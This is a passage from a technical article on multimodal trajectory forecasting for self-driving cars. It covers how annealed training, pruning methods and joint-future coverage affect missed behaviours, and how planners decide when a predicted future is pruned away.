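| Relaxed | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| Evolving | 9.84 | 1.89 |

Lower is better in both columns, and the methods rank in opposite order in the two. Ordinary winner-takes-all training had the lowest error for the closest prediction, but it placed the pedestrian all over the crossing, whatever the car was doing. With the evolving version, the network learned that the pedestrian waits for the car. Benchmarks that score only the closest trajectory would favour ordinary winner-takes-all training, even though it describes the pedestrian's behaviour less well.

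Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) made the transition gradual in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*. Their method gives each component a share of the correction that depends on its error, $\ell_k$, and on a temperature, $T$:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(-\ell_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(-\ell_j / T)}$$

At a high temperature the shares are almost equal. As it falls towards zero, the closest component takes everything. In the update example, the distances were 22.4, 8.2 and 38.0 metres. Using these as the errors gives the following shares:

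| Temperature | Straight on | Wide right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| 10 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Perera and colleagues also worked out when the components separate. If the error is the squared distance, they all gather at the average future until the temperature drops to twice the largest variance of the futures. In the example of cars that end at 0 or 10 metres, the variance is 25, so the components separate at a temperature of 50.

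This explains why components A and B stalled. Their standard deviation is 5 metres, so the likelihood divides the squared distances by 2 × 5², which is also 50. Likelihood training left the standard deviation at 5 metres, but an annealing schedule lowers the temperature regardless. At a temperature of 20, the best position for A changes from 4.9 to 4.75 metres, and the two components start to move apart.

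Xu, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) applied the method to driving in *Annealed Winner-Takes-All for Motion Forecasting*. They trained MTR in three ways and scored six trajectories from each version, counting a miss when the closest endpoint was more than 2 metres off. One version started with 64 components and used non-maximum suppression, which removes near-duplicates, to choose six.

| Training of MTR | Components in training | Miss rate, Argoverse 2 | Miss rate, Waymo |
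|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 6 | 56% | 58% |
| Winner-takes-all, then suppression | 64 | 30% | 31% |
| Annealed | 6 | 19% | 18% |

Annealing more than halved the miss rate without adding components, so most of the misses with six components came from training rather than from the number of components. It also took about 20% less training time than the version with 64 components.

The benefit depends on the network. Wayformer already worked well with six components, and annealing reduced its miss rate only from 24% to 22% on Argoverse 2 and from 22% to 21% on Waymo. For MTR, relaxed and evolving training came within about a percentage point of annealing, so correcting the losing components early seems to matter more there than the exact formula.

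Cooling must also follow a suitable schedule. Xu and colleagues found that the starting temperature and decay rate of an exponential schedule made little difference within a reasonable range. But when they used a linear schedule, MTR's miss rate on Argoverse 2 was 52%, and Wayformer's on Waymo was 66%. Perera and colleagues list the choice of schedule as a limitation of the method, along with the longer training that slow cooling may require.

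Annealing does not change the goal of training. *Compote* (2026), which applies the annealed loss to recommender systems, proves that this loss becomes the winner-takes-all loss as the temperature approaches zero. A network with 64 annealed components would therefore still tend to over-segment. Annealing helps by making it possible to train a network that outputs only six trajectories, which need no pruning.

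More recent forecasters modify winner-takes-all training in other ways:

- *Recall to Predict* combines the winner-takes-all loss with a term meant to keep the anchors it retrieves varied.
- *BEVTraj* (2025) refines its trajectories in stages and chooses the winner again at later stages, so a poor early match need not last.
- *CogDrive* adds a penalty that keeps the probabilities of different components apart. The penalty acts on the probabilities, so it does not by itself move two similar trajectories apart.
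- Zhou and colleagues correct the earliest close match in a sequence of trajectories instead of the closest one overall.

### Three ways to prune

To reduce K trajectories to M, software can select some of them or merge them. The example with six straight trajectories and ten right turns shows how the methods differ. Suppose M is six and the trajectories end at 2-metre intervals, with the straight ones ending 40 to 50 metres ahead and the right turns ending 15 metres ahead and 10 to 28 metres to the right.

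**Greedy selection** sorts the trajectories by probability and keeps the first M. In the example, it keeps the six straight ones.

**Non-maximum suppression** also starts with the highest probability, but removes near-duplicates:

1. Keep the most probable trajectory that remains.
2. Delete every other trajectory that ends within a set distance of it.
3. Repeat until the list has M trajectories.

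The result depends on the distance. If it is 1.2 metres, nothing in the example is close enough to delete, so the list is the same as with greedy selection. If it is 3 metres, the software keeps the straight trajectories at 40, 44 and 48 metres (taking the shortest first when probabilities are equal). It then has three places left for right turns. But if the distance is greater than the width of a lane, the software could delete a trajectory in the next lane.

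**Merging** combines trajectories. Wu and colleagues use a weighted form of K-means:

1. Choose M starting centres.
2. Assign each of the K trajectories to the centre with the nearest endpoint.
3. Move each centre to the average of its trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

Merging recovers the right turn even if all six centres start on straight trajectories. In the first round, all ten right turns join the centre at 40 metres and pull it to the right. In the second, the straight trajectory leaves that group, and the centre settles on the average right turn, 15 metres ahead and 19 metres to the right. Its members' probabilities add up to 0.40, which makes it the most probable trajectory on the list.

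*MultiPath++* chooses the starting centres for the merge more carefully, picking each new one to cover as much additional probability as possible within a set distance. It then adjusts the centres using soft assignments and adds up the probabilities. It also widens each merged component's spread to reflect the distance between its members, which helps only if the planner uses the spread.

The next table compares the lists under the assumption that the car ends exactly at one of the sixteen endpoints, with the probabilities given. A miss means that the nearest listed endpoint is more than 2 metres from where the car ends.

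| Method | Straight trajectories | Right turns | Misses | Average endpoint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 6 | 0 | 40% | 12.7 m |
| Suppression, 1.2 m | 6 | 0 | 40% | 12.7 m |
| Suppression, 3 m | 3 | 3 | 16% | 2.0 m |
| Merging by K-means | 5 | 1 | 32% | 2.2 m |
| First step of *MultiPath++*, 3 m | 2 | 4 | 0% | 1.3 m |

Merging reduces the average error by more than 80% but the number of misses by only a fifth. Its single predicted right turn ends in the middle of an 18-metre range of endpoints, so most turning cars end more than 2 metres away from it. A planner could still account for the possibility that the car may turn, although its estimate of when the car will cross a given point could be wrong.

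### Tests with 64 components and five trajectories

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on nuScenes and Waymo data, using Wayformer, MTR-e2e (a version of MTR) and EMP, a small forecaster built for speed. Each network predicted 64 trajectories, which the team reduced to five. They set the suppression distance to 1.2 metres. For comparison, they also trained each network to output five trajectories directly.

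Each cell gives the minFDE, which is the endpoint error of the best trajectory, and then the miss rate.

| Network and data | Greedy | Suppression | Merging | Trained for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e, nuScenes | 5.37 m, 62.3% | 4.44 m, 52.1% | 2.85 m, 53.5% | 2.94 m, 50.8% |
| EMP, nuScenes | 4.86 m, 59.6% | 4.40 m, 52.5% | 2.53 m, 50.7% | 2.45 m, 47.5% |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.29 m, 71.2% | 7.02 m, 63.7% | 3.05 m, 62.7% | 2.98 m, 58.4% |
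| MTR-e2e, Waymo | 6.34 m, 63.4% | 5.86 m, 59.1% | 3.55 m, 60.2% | 3.39 m, 55.6% |
| EMP, Waymo | 9.26 m, 66.5% | 6.66 m, 63.1% | 3.86 m, 65.8% | 3.46 m, 57.7% |
| Wayformer, Waymo | 10.99 m, 69.5% | 10.78 m, 68.4% | 4.97 m, 75.7% | 3.71 m, 62.4% |

Merging reduced the endpoint error by 44% to 63% compared with greedy selection. This supports the argument about over-segmentation, because if the most probable trajectories had been the best, averaging them with their neighbours would have helped less.

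Suppression, however, had a lower miss rate than merging in four of the six comparisons, including all three on Waymo. For Wayformer on Waymo, merging made more forecasts roughly right, cutting the endpoint error from 10.994 to 4.968 metres, but fewer were close enough to count as hits, so the miss rate rose from 0.695 to 0.757.

Merging candidate trajectories can reduce the average error while increasing the number of misses. Suppose a car is equally likely to end at 0, 5, 10 or 15 metres, and the list has room for one trajectory. Keeping the one that ends at 0 metres gives an average error of 7.5 metres and misses three of the four cases. Merging all four into one that ends at 7.5 metres lowers the average error to 5 metres but misses all four cases.

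Wu and colleagues also tested a way to correct the probabilities without changing any of the 64 trajectories. It uses one round of expectation-maximisation, the classical method of fitting a mixture. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) explains that this method alternates between calculating responsibilities and updating the components to match them. The team calculated each component's responsibility for the recorded futures in the training data. They trained a small additional network to predict those responsibilities instead of a single winner, so a future between two similar trajectories now counts partly towards both.

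In the example with three clusters, this was enough to put one component from each cluster in the top three. The results with real driving data were mixed. EMP is missing from the table because it does not predict the spreads that the calculation needs.

| Network and selection method | Miss rate before and after, nuScenes | Miss rate before and after, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, greedy | 71.2% → 65.1% | 69.5% → 75.7% |
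| Wayformer, suppression | 63.7% → 60.5% | 68.4% → 75.3% |
| MTR-e2e, greedy | 62.3% → 55.1% | 63.4% → 62.5% |
| MTR-e2e, suppression | 52.1% → 50.0% | 59.1% → 60.3% |

On nuScenes the correction reduced both the miss rate and the average error in every case. On Waymo it reduced the average error by 6% to 9%, but the miss rate rose in three of four cases. The corrected greedy figure for Wayformer, 75.7%, is the same as the figure for merging. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the similar rise with suppression suggests the increase is real.

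The correction mostly moves probability between neighbouring trajectories, because a component that goes straight on has almost no responsibility for a recorded right turn. The ten right turns in the earlier example would still have a total probability of 0.4, and one of them would reach the top six only if that probability became concentrated on a few of them.

The miss rates in these experiments are too high to represent a well-trained forecaster. Wayformer, trained for five trajectories, had an endpoint error of 3.71 metres on Waymo. Xu and colleagues used the same software framework and measured 1.46 metres with six trajectories and ordinary winner-takes-all training. One more trajectory is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The comparisons between pruning methods are still useful, because each pruned set comes from the same 64 trajectories, but a stronger network or a suppression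 distance above 1.2 metres might change the ranking.

Training for five trajectories directly gave the lowest miss rate in all six comparisons. Similarly, in *MultiPath++*, a network that output six trajectories had a lower miss rate (41.0%) than one that merged 64 into six (47.3%). The paper's text describes merging as an improvement in miss rate, which contradicts its table. Merging did improve a different score, which takes the ranking of the trajectories into account.

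Xu and colleagues found the reverse for MTR, which did much worse when trained with six components than with 64, unless they used annealing or a similar method. Short lists therefore seem to work well when training keeps every component in use. Wu and colleagues recommend direct training when the designer knows the final number in advance. If the number may change later, they suggest merging, which slows the forecaster, or the probability correction, which adds little computation while the car is driving.

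## How many futures a busy intersection holds and how many are missed

Even a perfect forecaster misses some futures if an intersection has more possible futures than the forecaster can output. It reaches this limit much sooner when it predicts all agents' futures jointly than when it predicts each agent's separately, because every additional agent multiplies the number of combinations.

### Five agents and 243 joint futures

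In this invented example, five agents approach a junction. Each has a usual option, such as staying in its lane, with probability 0.90, and two others with probabilities 0.07 and 0.03. That makes 3⁵, or 243, joint futures.

Suppose the agents choose independently and the forecaster knows all the probabilities exactly. Its six most probable joint futures are:

- the one in which all five agents take their usual option, with a probability of 0.90⁵, or 0.590;
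- the five in which one agent takes its 0.07 option and the others do the usual thing, each with a probability of 0.90⁴ × 0.07, or 0.046.

The six listed futures have a total probability of 82%, so the list omits 18%. About 10 of those 18 percentage points are futures in which a single agent takes its option with probability 0.03. In the other 8, two or more agents do something other than their usual option. The list includes no futures in which this happens, although it happens about once in every twelve visits to the junction.

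A longer list covers more, but each extra future adds less. Covering 95% takes 20 joint futures, and covering 99% takes 49. Separate forecasts need only 15 trajectories to include every option of every agent, but they don't show which options occur together.

With the same three options per agent, the share that six joint futures can cover falls quickly as agents are added:

| Agents | Joint futures | Covered by the best six |
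|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 27 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 243 | 82.0% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 59.8% |

### When the agents' choices are linked

Real road users react to each other and to the same events, so their choices are correlated. The next table uses the same five agents and probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and varies only the correlation between their choices.

| Link between the agents | Joint futures that can occur | Covered by the best six |
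|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 82% |
| At most one agent departs from its usual option | 11 | 85% |
| All five choose alike | 3 | 100% |

Correlation can therefore make the problem much smaller, but only if the forecaster learns how the agents' choices are linked. Separate forecasts for each agent don't show those links, since the same forecasts fit all three rows. Software that multiplies the separate probabilities treats the agents as independent, whether or not they are.

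Suppose all five agents actually make the same choice, because they all pull over when an ambulance approaches. Each agent's probability of pulling over is 0.07. The software's list still covers the 90% of cases in which everyone carries on as usual, but its other five futures never happen. The software assigns a probability of 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000, to all five pulling over, when the true probability is 7%.

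*BEVTraj* describes a partial remedy for forecasters that predict each agent separately. The software builds several joint futures, each with one trajectory per agent. It favors probable trajectories but penalizes any that stay close to one already chosen for the same joint future, which makes combinations in which agents collide less likely. The penalty would not help with the ambulance, because cars that pull over together need not come close to each other.

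### Counting modes at a junction without signals

Roh, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Topological Invariance for Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, studied a four-way junction with no signs, signals or priority rules. They define a mode by where each agent leaves the junction and on which side each pair of agents pass each other, which usually shows who went first. The software determines the side by tracking whether an imaginary line from one agent to the other turns clockwise or anticlockwise.

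The number of modes grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with three exits each have 81 combinations of exits. They also form six pairs, and each pair can pass in two ways, which gives 64 combinations. Multiplying 81 by 64 gives 5,184. Roh and colleagues mention a figure of 162 possible modes but don't derive it.

They mainly argue that there are far fewer likely modes than a raw count would give, because the shape of the junction and the drivers' wish to avoid delays and collisions rule out many combinations. For example, if two cars from opposite directions both turn right, their paths never meet and the line between them can rotate in only one direction. Their forecaster therefore samples probable modes and predicts a trajectory for each agent in each mode.

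They tested a planner that used these forecasts in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 50 trials per setting. Trials that lasted more than 30 seconds also counted as collisions. In the harder setting, with faster vehicles, the planner's collision rate was 0% with three agents and 30% with four. A planner that treated other vehicles only as obstacles had rates of 86% and 88%.

The team suggests that the jump from zero to 30% may come from the larger number of modes, but also mentions that the training set for four agents had fewer than half as many examples as the one for three. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The jump did not show up in the usual error measure, the average error of the closest prediction, which was 0.30 metres with three agents and 0.26 with four in a separate test of the forecasts alone.

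### Miss rates with three and six trajectories

Nobody knows how many futures were possible in a recorded scene, so researchers measure how often the forecast misses the one that occurred. QCNet's miss rate, for example, fell from 20.1% with three predicted trajectories to 12.5% with six.

Zhou and colleagues also report miss rates by agent type for their own two forecasters, one that predicts each agent separately and one that predicts agents jointly. Both output six futures, and the miss rates are averages over several prediction horizons.

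| Agent type | Miss rate, separate forecasts | Miss rate, joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 11.3% | 28.4% |
| Pedestrians | 7.8% | 36.0% |
| Cyclists | 17.1% | 49.0% |
| All | 12.0% | 37.8% |

The joint forecaster had the lowest overall miss rate of the eleven entries that Zhou and colleagues compare, even though it missed almost half the cases involving cyclists. The next lowest overall rate was 41.7%, and Waymo's own basic network missed 77.5%. The "All" row is the plain average of the three road-user types, so cyclists count as much as cars, no matter how few cyclists are in the data.

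Joint forecasts miss more often than separate ones partly because a joint forecast has to be right about both agents. If a forecaster misses each agent 12% of the time, independently, it misses at least one of the two 23% of the time. The gap widens further because the joint task has a stricter rule for a hit and Waymo chose agents that interact.

A longer list also has an automatic advantage, because adding predictions cannot raise the miss rate. The rate can therefore fall even when the added predictions cover no new behaviour.

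Suppose a car will certainly go straight on and is equally likely to end anywhere along a 24-metre stretch of its lane. A predicted trajectory counts as a hit if it ends within 2 metres of where the car does, so each one covers 4 metres of road. Three well-spaced trajectories cover half the stretch, which gives a miss rate of 50%. Six cover all of it and reduce the miss rate to zero, even though they all still predict the same behaviour, driving straight on.

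### Inaccurate paths and absent behaviours

The same example shows that a forecaster can miss even when it predicts the right behaviour. With three trajectories, it predicted the right manoeuvre every time but missed half the cases because it got the distance wrong. For a planner, a car that arrives a second early is a different problem from a car that turns when every predicted trajectory goes straight.

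*Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that helps to tell these apart by labelling how each pair of nearby agents pass each other. For each pair, the software finds the moment, if any, when the second agent draws level with the first, measured along the first agent's direction of travel, and records which side the second agent is on. A crossing car that went first is already on the far side, while one that waited is still on the near side. Each joint future's score is the share of these labels that match the recording, and the measure keeps the best score on the list.

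The team tested QCNet on Waymo's interactive scenes, combining its separate trajectories into six joint futures. The best of the six got 95.1% of the labels right, while the most probable one got 86.0%. The closest joint future still ended an average of 4.5 metres from where the agents went. This suggests that in many scenes the forecast contained roughly the right interaction but the wrong distances or speeds.

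The 95.1% probably makes the forecaster look better than it is. The score covers all pairs of agents within 50 metres of each other, and most pairs never draw level, so many labels are easy to get right. The score also ignores when agents pass each other.

Azevedo and colleagues then trained QCNet to predict the labels as well as the trajectories, which reduced its average endpoint error by 5%. The best label score improved in 793 scenes, about 2% of the total, and in those scenes the endpoint error fell by an average of 1.5 metres. Predicting the interaction correctly can therefore reduce the error substantially, but with six joint futures it did so in relatively few scenes.

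### Which vehicle goes first

All these measures are based on the future that happened. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also covers futures that could have happened. It tests whether the forecast for two vehicles whose paths cross allowed for either one going first.

The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of vehicles that start on different paths, later share a stretch of road and reach it within 6 seconds of each other. Of the 16,756 pairs in the nuScenes scenes that Hugenholtz searched, 351 qualified, or 2.1%. The validation scenes used for the test contained 41 of them.
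2. At each time step, simulate two alternatives along the vehicles' recorded paths. In one, vehicle A accelerates and vehicle B brakes. In the other, they swap roles. Both stay within the limits of comfortable driving.
3. Discard any alternative that ends in a collision. If both remain, either vehicle can still go first.
4. Check whether the listed joint futures include both orders. Stop once only one order is feasible.

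Hugenholtz uses "mode collapse" for any missing order, regardless of cause. That is broader than the training failure of the same name, so the table below uses the term "omitted order" instead.

The thesis compares AgentFormer, a neural network that predicts five joint futures, with two simpler models. The constant-velocity model keeps every vehicle at its present speed and heading, so it predicts a single future. The "oracle" is given the paths that the vehicles will take but not their speeds. It tries combinations of accelerating, braking and keeping a steady speed, removes those with collisions and lists the five with the highest average speed.

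| Model | Most probable future has the real order | Any listed future has the real order | A feasible order is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

All figures are shares of time steps, with a prediction horizon of 6 seconds. Hugenholtz also tested a fourth model, CTT, but could not reproduce its published results.

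AgentFormer omitted the vehicles' actual order in 10.7% of time steps, but it omitted at least one feasible order in 69.8%. In one scene, either vehicle could have gone first for 11 consecutive time steps. AgentFormer included the actual order in all 11 but both orders in only two, so a test against the recording alone would not have detected the nine omissions.

An order can be feasible and still very unlikely, so the 69.8% is not a rate of dangerous omissions. In the cases Hugenholtz examined where the alternative order was missing throughout, the vehicles' speeds already made it improbable. The constant-velocity model also predicted the real order more often than AgentFormer's most probable future did, so speed and heading often determine who goes first.

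The more worrying result is that for 2 of the 41 pairs, at the last time step when either vehicle could still go first, none of AgentFormer's five predicted futures showed the order in which the vehicles then went. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the vehicles may still have been far apart at that point.

Hugenholtz attributes the oracle's 18.6% to the limit of five joint futures, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. That is probably only part of the explanation. The test checks whether both orders for each pair appear somewhere on the list. Two joint futures can cover every pair if the second reverses the order in which all the vehicles go and is physically possible. The oracle keeps the fastest combinations, whether or not they differ in who goes first, so its selection rule may cause some of its omissions.

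Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) based their paper *Mode Collapse Happens* on the thesis, with the same main figures. They say that judging the danger of an omitted order would require a simulation in which a planner acts on the forecasts.

### Futures that the metrics never check

minADE, minFDE and miss rate compare a forecast with one recorded future, so they detect an omitted behaviour only when it happens. Suppose 3% of oncoming cars at some junctions turn across the ego vehicle's path, and a forecaster never predicts that turn. It can still score a hit in the other 97% of cases. If 5% of the benchmark's test cases come from such junctions, the omission adds 0.15 percentage points to the miss rate, which is less than a third of the miss-rate difference between QCNet and ModeSeq with six trajectories.

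Benchmarks with many scenes do penalise a model for missing a behaviour, but in proportion to how often the behaviour occurs, regardless of how dangerous it is. Missing a rare left turn into the ego vehicle's path counts no more than missing an equally rare turn into a driveway on the far side of the road.

Distance measures can even favour a forecaster that misses more of the feasible orders. On nuScenes as a whole, Hugenholtz and colleagues found that AgentFormer's closest joint future ended an average of 6.48 metres from the recorded positions, compared with 8.41 metres for the oracle's. Yet AgentFormer omitted feasible orders nearly four times as often as the oracle. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the distances cover all scenes and the omissions cover only the 41 pairs.

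The measure Azevedo and colleagues proposed has the same limitation. It scores only the joint future that best matches the recorded interaction, so a list that contains this interaction six times gets the same score as one that also contains the alternatives.

Closest-trajectory measures also fail to penalise the opposite error of predicting implausible futures, as Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues (2022) point out in *DiPA*. An absurd trajectory does not affect the score if another on the list is closer to what happened, but it may make a planner brake hard for a car that was not going to turn. Knittel and colleagues recommend adding measures that account for the predicted probabilities. These penalise a forecaster for giving unlikely futures too much probability, but they also use only one recorded future per scene.

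Testing directly for missed futures requires generating the alternatives, as Hugenholtz did, and the result depends on the rules used to generate them. Hugenholtz kept each vehicle on its recorded path, so the test could detect a missing order in which vehicles might cross the intersection, but not a turn that a vehicle might have taken instead.

### Four causes of an unmodelled future

An unmodelled future is a plausible behaviour that no trajectory given to the planner represents. It has four possible causes, and increasing K directly fixes only one of them.

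| Cause | What happened | Effect of a larger K |
|---|---|---|
| K too small | The components represent different behaviours, but there are more behaviours than components | Helps, if the extra components reach the planner |
| Collapse | Several components represent the same behaviour and leave others without one | Sometimes helps, but better training can do more |
| Pruning | A component represented the behaviour, but the software removed it | Does not help unless M also grows, and may do harm |
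| Absence from the training data | The network had no similar examples to learn from | Does not help |

An engineer can narrow down why a behaviour is missing by looking at all K components before pruning. If one of them represents the behaviour, pruning removed it. If none does and several are near-duplicates, the likely cause is collapse. If none does and all are clearly different, K was probably too small. In both of these last two cases, the engineer also has to search the training data for similar scenes, because a lack of examples can look like either collapse or a small K.

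In the example with five agents, futures are missed only because K is too small, since the forecaster's probabilities are all correct. Increasing K from 6 to 20 reduces the omitted share from 18% to 5%. A modest K may be enough for a single agent with a few options. For a large group, raising K enough takes much more computation, because the planner has to check every joint future it receives.

Extra components can help a network cover more behaviours, but MTR missed less often with six components and annealed training than with 64 components and ordinary training. Joint forecasts can also collapse onto one behaviour. In one scene from Azevedo and colleagues, their improved network predicted the same way of passing in most of its joint futures and never predicted that one car would go straight on while the other turned left.

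Pruning causes a miss when the forecaster finds the behaviour but then discards it. Adding components does not address this problem, and over-segmentation can make it worse. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of pruning by changing the selection method while keeping the same 64 trajectories, and the miss rate changed. Keeping more trajectories, or choosing them better, would address the problem.

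A larger K adds no training examples, because the extra components learn from the same recordings as the existing ones. Crossing conflicts are scarce in some datasets. Hugenholtz found 351 pairs in nuScenes, 310 of them in the training scenes. Roh and colleagues found too few interactions at uncontrolled junctions in public datasets, so they generated their own in a simulator, then removed every episode that contained a collision. Their forecaster therefore had no examples in which two drivers both failed to give way.

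A designer can add unusual trajectories to the list by hand, or generate them from a vehicle model as CoverNet's second version does. The network still has to estimate the probability of each one. If it has no examples of a trajectory to learn from, it will probably give that trajectory a very low probability, and pruning may remove it before it reaches the planner.

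## What a planner does when a future is missing

A planner compares possible paths and speeds for the ego vehicle by scoring each one against the forecaster's list of futures. The score usually combines penalties for collisions, delay and discomfort. If the list omits a behaviour, the planner scores the options as though that behaviour were impossible. The harm depends on how large a penalty the behaviour would have produced and how early the car can detect it starting.

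### Four planning rules

In the formulas below, $a$ is a plan for the ego vehicle, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_M$ are the predicted futures, and $\pi_m$ is the probability of future $m$. $C(a, \hat{y}_m)$ is the cost of the plan if future $m$ happens.

An expected-cost planner weights each cost by the probability of the future and chooses the plan with the lowest total:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, C(a, \hat{y}_m)$$

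A planner can instead cap the probability of a collision at a small value, $\varepsilon$, and choose the cheapest plan that stays below the cap:

$$\min_{a}\ C_0(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, P(\text{collision} \mid a, \hat{y}_m) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $C_0(a)$ covers only delay and discomfort. Engineers call the cap a chance constraint. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner that uses one.

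A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \max_{m}\ C(a, \hat{y}_m)$$

All three rules, in this basic form, produce one plan for the whole horizon. But a driver who sees a car hesitate at a junction doesn't need to settle everything at once. The driver can ease off, watch for a second and then decide. Contingency planning copies this by giving all futures the same opening, $a_0$, and each future its own continuation, $b_m$:

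$$\min_{a_0,\, b_1, \dots, b_M}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\, C\big((a_0, b_m),\ \hat{y}_m\big)$$

If the plan's shared opening is too short, the plan branches before the car can tell what the other driver intends. If it is too long, one plan has to suit every future for longer than necessary, and the car may miss a gap in the traffic. In *Multimodal Manoeuvre and Trajectory Prediction for Automated Driving on Highways*, Mozaffari, Alipour Sormoli and colleagues (2023) shared only the first control input. To save time, their planner also branched only on the futures of the vehicle that most affected the ego vehicle.

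In *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024), Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues adjusted the length of the opening to suit the scene. Their software estimates when the predicted trajectories will be far enough apart, relative to their spreads, for the car to tell which one the other driver is following. *CoPlanner* (2025) samples several possible openings for the whole scene and several continuations of each.

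### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a corner where a pedestrian is standing. The forecaster assigns a probability of 0.60 to the pedestrian waiting, 0.35 to crossing the other street and 0.05 to stepping into the ego vehicle's path. The planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision, 10 to waiting until the pedestrian's intention is clear, and 0 to driving on if the pedestrian stays out of the way.

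With all three futures on the list, the expected cost of going is:

$$0.60 \times 0 + 0.35 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1000 = 50$$

The penalty for waiting is only 10, so the car waits. If pruning removes the third future, the penalty for going appears to be 0 and the car goes. The pedestrian will still step out one time in twenty. Over 100 such encounters, going would add up to about 5,000 in collision penalties, compared with 1,000 for waiting.

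The other rules lead to the same mistake. For the contingency planner, the next table adds the option of slowing down, which carries a penalty of 2 and leaves enough room to stop if the pedestrian steps out. Stopping then adds a further penalty of 10.

| Planning rule | All three futures listed | Third future pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Waits (10 against 50) | Goes |
| Collision probability capped at 1% | Waits (going carries a 5% risk) | Goes |
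| Worst case | Waits (10 against 1,000) | Goes |
| Contingency | Slows down (2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5) | Goes |

Even the worst-case planner proceeds, because it accounts only for the futures on its list. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.95, so a planner could detect that 5% is missing, but it could not determine where the pedestrian would be. If the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the planner can no longer detect that anything is missing.

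In this example, going is the better choice only when the pedestrian's probability of stepping out is below 1%. Pruning by probability does not use this threshold, so it deletes the only future that affects the decision and keeps the other two. If the planner could receive only one future, the least probable of the three would be the most useful.

Bouzidi and colleagues therefore select futures partly by their danger. Their software first groups the predicted trajectories, separating two of them if the ego vehicle's planned path passes between them. From each group it keeps the trajectory with the highest score:

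$$D_m = R_m + \lambda \pi_m$$

$R_m$ is the estimated probability that the ego vehicle's plan leads to a collision in future $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that future's probability. The second term keeps likely but harmless futures on the list, since a planner that received only dangerous ones would drive too cautiously.

The weakness is that $R_m$ depends on the previous cycle's plan. If the car had planned to stop for the pedestrian, the future in which the pedestrian steps into the road would look harmless and might drop off the list. The next plan could then be to go. In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that selecting futures based on the previous plan can omit dangerous ones when the plan changes.

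### Simulated merges with one to five futures

The 2024 experiments come close to directly testing the effect of missing futures, because the planners used different numbers of predictions from the same forecaster, MTR. The team simulated 100 random motorway merges. In the table, "single plan" means one plan has to suit every future the planner uses.

| Planner | Futures used | Merges completed | Abandoned | Collisions | Computing time |
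|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Most probable one | 89 | 5 | 6 | 22 ms |
| Contingency | Two most probable | 89 | 8 | 3 | 50 ms |
| Contingency | Three most probable | 89 | 9 | 2 | 92 ms |
| Contingency | Four most probable | 90 | 9 | 1 | 167 ms |
| Contingency, adjusted opening | Two selected by score | 94 | 5 | 1 | 64 ms |
| Single plan | Five most probable | 86 | 14 | 0 | 73 ms |

Collisions fell as the planner considered more futures, but the counts are small, and the difference between one collision and three could be chance. In a second set of 100 merges, in the 2025 paper, the planner again had six collisions with one future and one collision with four.

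Much of the fifth planner's advantage came from adjusting the opening. When the team kept the selected futures but removed that adjustment, the planner completed 89 merges and had two collisions, about the same as with the three most probable futures.

An intersection test shows more clearly how the choice of futures matters. Another vehicle, which had right of way, could turn right before the ego vehicle's path or drive straight across it. At first, MTR's most probable trajectories were right turns. When the vehicle drove straight across, the planner that used only the most probable trajectory had to brake hard to avoid a collision. The planner that used the top two also did badly because neither included the crossing. With one trajectory for each behaviour, selected by score, the ego vehicle braked slightly at the start and could still respond to either behaviour.

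In 2025 the team replaced selection with a way of combining predicted futures. For each future, the software calculates a corridor, the stretch of road the ego vehicle can use over time without hitting anyone. Where two corridors overlap enough, it keeps only the part they share, so one branch is safe in both futures and the planner can account for more futures than it has branches. With two branches, the planner completed 96 of 100 merges without a collision, and a third branch did not improve on that.

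The method can still drop a rare behaviour that needs its own response, because if more than two corridors remain after merging, the two-branch planner keeps only the two with the highest total probability. The corridors also cover only the six trajectories that MTR predicts.

### Needless braking

A longer list can also make a car stop for no good reason. Suppose a pedestrian at a bus stop has a 0.1% chance of stepping into the road. With the same penalties as before, going has an average penalty of 1 and waiting has a penalty of 10, so the car should go. But a forecaster with 64 components has 20 that lead into the road, and it gives each a probability of 0.1%. These add up to 2%, so the average penalty for going appears to be 20 and the car waits.

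Pruning to the six most probable trajectories would have removed all 20 and let the car go. The same pruning caused the wrong decision at the street corner. Whether pruning helps or harms depends on how accurate the small probabilities are.

The error is larger if the planner ignores probabilities. Knittel and colleagues point out that some forecasts weight all their trajectories equally. With six trajectories, one stray trajectory into the road would have a weight of one sixth, and the planner would calculate an expected penalty of 167 for going. A worst-case planner would stop for that trajectory however unlikely it was.

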